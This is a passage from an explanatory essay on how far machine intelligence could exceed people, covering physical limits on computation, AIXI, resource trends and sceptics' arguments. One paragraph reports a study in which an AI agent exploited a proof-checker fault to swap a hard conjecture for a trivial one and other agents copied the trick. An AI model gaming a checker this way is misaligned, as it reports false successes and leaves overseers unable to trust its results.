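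Real chips use far more energy than this minimum. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times as much to store a bit reliably, each arithmetic operation switches many transistors, and charging the wires between them takes more energy still. Adding these up, Ho and colleagues estimate that chips of the present kind could eventually perform 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times as many as in 2023. Each operation would still use as much energy as erasing 74,000 bits at Landauer's minimum. A chip at that limit could perform about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on the brain's 20 watts, about 90 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

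Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a computer could in principle avoid Landauer's minimum by using only reversible steps, which erase nothing. It would still have to erase its errors, and nobody has built a large machine of this kind.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that the energy use of present semiconductor technology is a significant, perhaps insurmountable, barrier to artificial general intelligence. Energy efficiency could improve by an estimated factor of 200, which weakens this argument because a machine that draws 200 kilowatts would then draw only one.

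Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, also calculated the most computation that any machine could do. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and that time gets shorter as the system's energy rises. As a result,

maximum operations a second = 2 × energy ÷ (π × ħ)

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. By Einstein's E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. If the kilogram fills one litre, it can store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

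Such a computer would be unusable as a laptop, because all its matter would have turned into energy and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even with one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* also derives a tighter limit of 10⁴² operations a second for a one-kilogram quantum computer that performs its steps one at a time.

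Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second. That is 10²⁵ times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, which weighs only slightly more than a kilogram. Engineers may never get close to this, but physics clearly allows more computation than the brain performs.

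### Problems that more computation cannot solve

Some problems have no general solution, however powerful the computer. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and does the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Kurt Gödel proved a similar result in mathematics, that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

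These results give people no obvious advantage over machines, since nobody has a general method for solving the halting problem either. Genewein and colleagues mention one dissenting view, from the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can simulate.

Other problems have solutions that may take too long to find. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 82 cities has about 3 × 10¹²⁰ routes to choose from. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates that the whole universe can have performed only about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began, so no computer could have checked every route. But a limit on exhaustive search is weak evidence of what a clever method can do. Programs have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of points by ruling out most routes without checking each one.

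Mathematicians also haven't proved that these problems are as hard as they look. The exponential time hypothesis, for example, is the conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with its size. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems produced candidate refutations of it in 2026. If one is right, some problems are easier than most computer scientists believed.

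Unpredictable systems are a more serious obstacle, because intelligence can't make up for missing information. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow rapidly. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would delay it from reaching a given size by only about ten doublings, or 20 days. A superintelligence with the same instruments as a human forecaster would make better use of them, but it couldn't know what those instruments didn't record.

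Genewein and colleagues add two limits on action. Experiments on living things, economies and societies take place in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately, and building anything takes time, energy and materials. They caution that none of these limits shows whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

### The best possible agent

Theorists have also described what the upper end of intelligence would look like. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter build the Legg–Hutter score on the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or a whole simulated world. The agent acts, the environment responds with an observation and a reward, and the rewards in any one environment can add up to at most 1. The agent's score is

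intelligence = sum over all computable environments of 2⁻ᴷ × expected total reward

K measures how complex an environment is. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. In an invented example with only three environments, a specialist masters the most complex one and fails at the rest, while a generalist does moderately well in the two simpler ones:

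| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complex | 8 | 1/256 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Score | | | 0.004 | 0.091 |

The generalist scores 23 times as high. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, to have very low universal intelligence.

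AIXI is the hypothetical agent with the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world and gives simpler ones a higher probability. It then drops the descriptions that contradict what it observes. Before each action, it considers all possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXI has the best average performance over all environments, but it can still fail in a particular one. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Every yes wins a note and every no loses one, until the thirteenth, when the stranger shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player will have learned to say yes by then, but a less intelligent one who missed the pattern might say no and survive.

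No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program that describes its observations would require solving the halting problem, which means determining which programs ever stop. Computers can approximate AIXI, but simple methods need enormous amounts of computation. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to consider. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a brute-force search could consider programs only about three bits longer each year.

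*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the measure's emphasis on decisions but rejects its rule that simpler environments should count for more. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. If a different language makes one environment's description 20 bits longer, that environment counts about a millionth as much. Legg and Hutter reply that the difference between reasonable languages should be small, but Genewein and colleagues accept that it may matter in practice. Legg and Veness say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

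On the measure of intelligence associated with AIXI, no agent can score above 1, so intelligence has a maximum. But nobody has worked out a person's score, so the theory doesn't show how far that maximum is above the human level. A small difference in score could also make a large difference to what an agent can do in our world.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

Developers could run short of the resources they need to improve machines long before machines reach these theoretical limits. Genewein and colleagues think current growth might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about a thousand. They also think the present approach could reach its natural limits by then.

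Rough calculations show how long each trend could last at most. For electricity, Epoch AI's estimate is that the computing power of the AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of graphics chips doubles about every 2.7 years, or rises 1.29-fold a year, so

growth in power use = 2.5 ÷ 1.29 = 1.9-fold a year

The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, and all its data centres used 55 gigawatts in 2025. If AI used between a fifth and all of that 55 gigawatts, its demand would reach the world's present electricity supply between 2031 and 2034.

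Suppose companies now spend half a percent of the world's economic output on AI hardware. If that spending grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, it would equal today's entire output in about six years. At 1.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI's figures imply, it would take about ten.

| Resource | Latest date for the present trend to end | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New high-quality text | Later this decade | Estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite |
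| Electricity | 2031–2034 | AI's demand equals world supply |
| Money | 2032–2036 | AI spending equals world output |
| Efficiency of present kinds of chip | Mid-2040s | 200-fold gain at the current pace |

Growth in electricity use and spending would have to slow well before these dates, since people need power and money for other things. It is harder to say when chip supply would become a limit. If spending on chips grows 1.7-fold a year, chip output, measured in dollars, would have to rise about 14-fold in five years. Genewein and colleagues also warn that moving data between thousands of chips could become so slow that adding more brings little benefit.

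Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given AI task about fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Shortages of power and money therefore limit how fast machines improve and how many can run, but they may never set a maximum level of ability.

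A shortage of text also has possible remedies, since models can learn from simulations, the results of their own actions and their own best answers. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in this way, by searching for better moves than it would have chosen without searching and then learning from them. The method needs some way to pick out good answers, because models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse.

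### Experiments and harder research

Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and others that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, an increase of roughly 6 percent a year over half a century.

If AI systems could do the research, their numbers could grow much faster. Genewein and colleagues calculate that an 18-fold increase would take little more than a year if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a rate that includes extra spending on hardware. At constant spending, effective compute would grow fourfold a year, and the same increase would take about two years.

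Adding researchers does not make cells grow faster. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He points out that experiments on living things take days, months or years, and that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

The effect is easy to calculate:

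total time = time for experiments + time for thinking ÷ speed-up

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six for experiments and four for thinking. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast would finish the thinking in a day and a half, but the drug would still take six years. A machine that also thinks better can run fewer experiments, by choosing more informative ones or replacing some with simulations. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, there may be almost no waiting.

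Genewein and colleagues list four more obstacles and leave open how important each one is. The first is that neural networks may not be enough for general intelligence, however large they are. Current models have trouble learning continuously and planning reliably. Developers have dealt with many earlier weaknesses by adding to the basic design, but some of the remaining ones might require a different design.

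Another proposed obstacle is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors. Models learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed, so they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity. AlphaZero found strong ideas in chess and Go without learning from human games, but people had given it the rules and a clear definition of winning, which a machine that studies nature doesn't have at the start.

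Developers may also run out of ways to judge their machines. When a system's answers are better than any person's, people struggle to tell which of two answers is better, and a system judged by an automatic test may learn to exploit the test's faults. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found that a fault in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, so AI systems might help monitor one another. But an improvement process that rewards false successes could stall even with unlimited computing power.

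Finally, governments or companies could slow development after an accident or because of public opposition, though competition between countries discourages this. Such a decision could stop progress at any level of machine intelligence, but people would have chosen that limit.

### The sceptics' arguments

Kelly argues that there is no evidence that intelligence can expand without limit. He expects intelligence to be finite because every known physical quantity is finite, and he asks "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He also thinks that intelligence has many dimensions, and that no mind can be the best at all of them because improving one makes another worse.

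A blog post in reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, accepts that intelligence is finite and that no mind can be best at everything, but argues that the trade-offs Kelly has in mind come mostly from biology. Brains have to save energy, fit through the birth canal and help their owners get along in a group, and engineers can ignore these constraints when designing a machine. The post also notes that mental abilities tend to rise together in people, which is hard to explain if each gain requires an equal loss elsewhere.

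The reply is convincing about where the limit lies. Chess and Go programs passed the best players without slowing down, so human ability was certainly not the limit in those games. Kelly's point that intelligence has many dimensions has held up better, since the best models still fail at some tasks that ordinary people find easy.

Also in 2017, the software engineer François Chollet argued that ability depends on a person's surroundings as much as on the brain. A child who grew up without other people would never learn to speak, let alone do physics, and most of what an educated adult can do comes from civilisation. He concluded that a brilliant machine on its own would achieve little and could improve only as fast as the civilisation around it. The evidence on cumulative culture supports his premise.

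Chollet's conclusion is weaker, because machines have surroundings too. They train on much of what people have written, use the same software tools as people and can work in large groups. The brain also matters, since chimpanzees raised in human homes have never learned to talk or do arithmetic as children do. His argument still gives good reason to expect delays wherever progress depends on slow institutions or physical equipment.

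In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that it rests on growth assumptions without enough support. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, one claim he disputes is Bostrom's suggestion that machines become easier to improve as they become more capable. Thorstad replies that better hardware has brought diminishing gains in intelligence over the past fifty years, which suggests that improvement has been getting harder.

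The disagreement comes down to how much more work each improvement takes than the last. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of their ability also doubles the amount of research they can do:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × (increase in work needed ÷ 2)

If each doubling requires the same amount of work and the first takes 12 months, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and growth accelerates sharply. If the work doubles each time, every doubling takes 12 months, and growth is exponential. If the work quadruples each time, the first three doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months.

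Thorstad is right that sustained acceleration is a strong assumption. Genewein and colleagues agree, and add that growth in finite systems usually slows into an S-shaped curve. A brief speed-up, such as the one METR measured at Anthropic, cannot show that acceleration will last. But Thorstad's argument concerns the pace of improvement, and machines that doubled in ability only every few years could still go far beyond people.

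In 2025 Arle argued that gains in intelligence approach an asymptote, a level that a curve gets closer to without reaching. This is probably true of most individual tasks, because nobody can do better than perfectly. But the asymptote is hard to locate. A careful child already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so greater intelligence wouldn't improve their play, whereas the best possible chess is far beyond any person. A curve that will eventually level off may look like steady growth for most of its length, so researchers can't infer the final level from progress to date.

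### How close the limits are to people

Machines face limits near the human level mostly on tasks where more intelligence would help little. People already play simple games perfectly. A superintelligence would still have to wait five years for the results of a five-year medical trial, and it could not forecast a chaotic system far ahead without better measurements.

The physical limits on computation lie far above the human level. Even chips of the present kind could probably perform many times more operations per joule than the brain, and ordinary matter could in principle support vastly more computation. The limits of logic apply to people and machines alike, so they don't confine machines to the human level.

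Nobody knows how far present methods can go, whether machines can form fundamentally new concepts from raw observations, or whether developers can keep judging systems that outperform them. A limit in any of these areas could keep individual machines near the human level in some fields. Many copies working together might still achieve more than any group of people, if there is enough electricity to run them.
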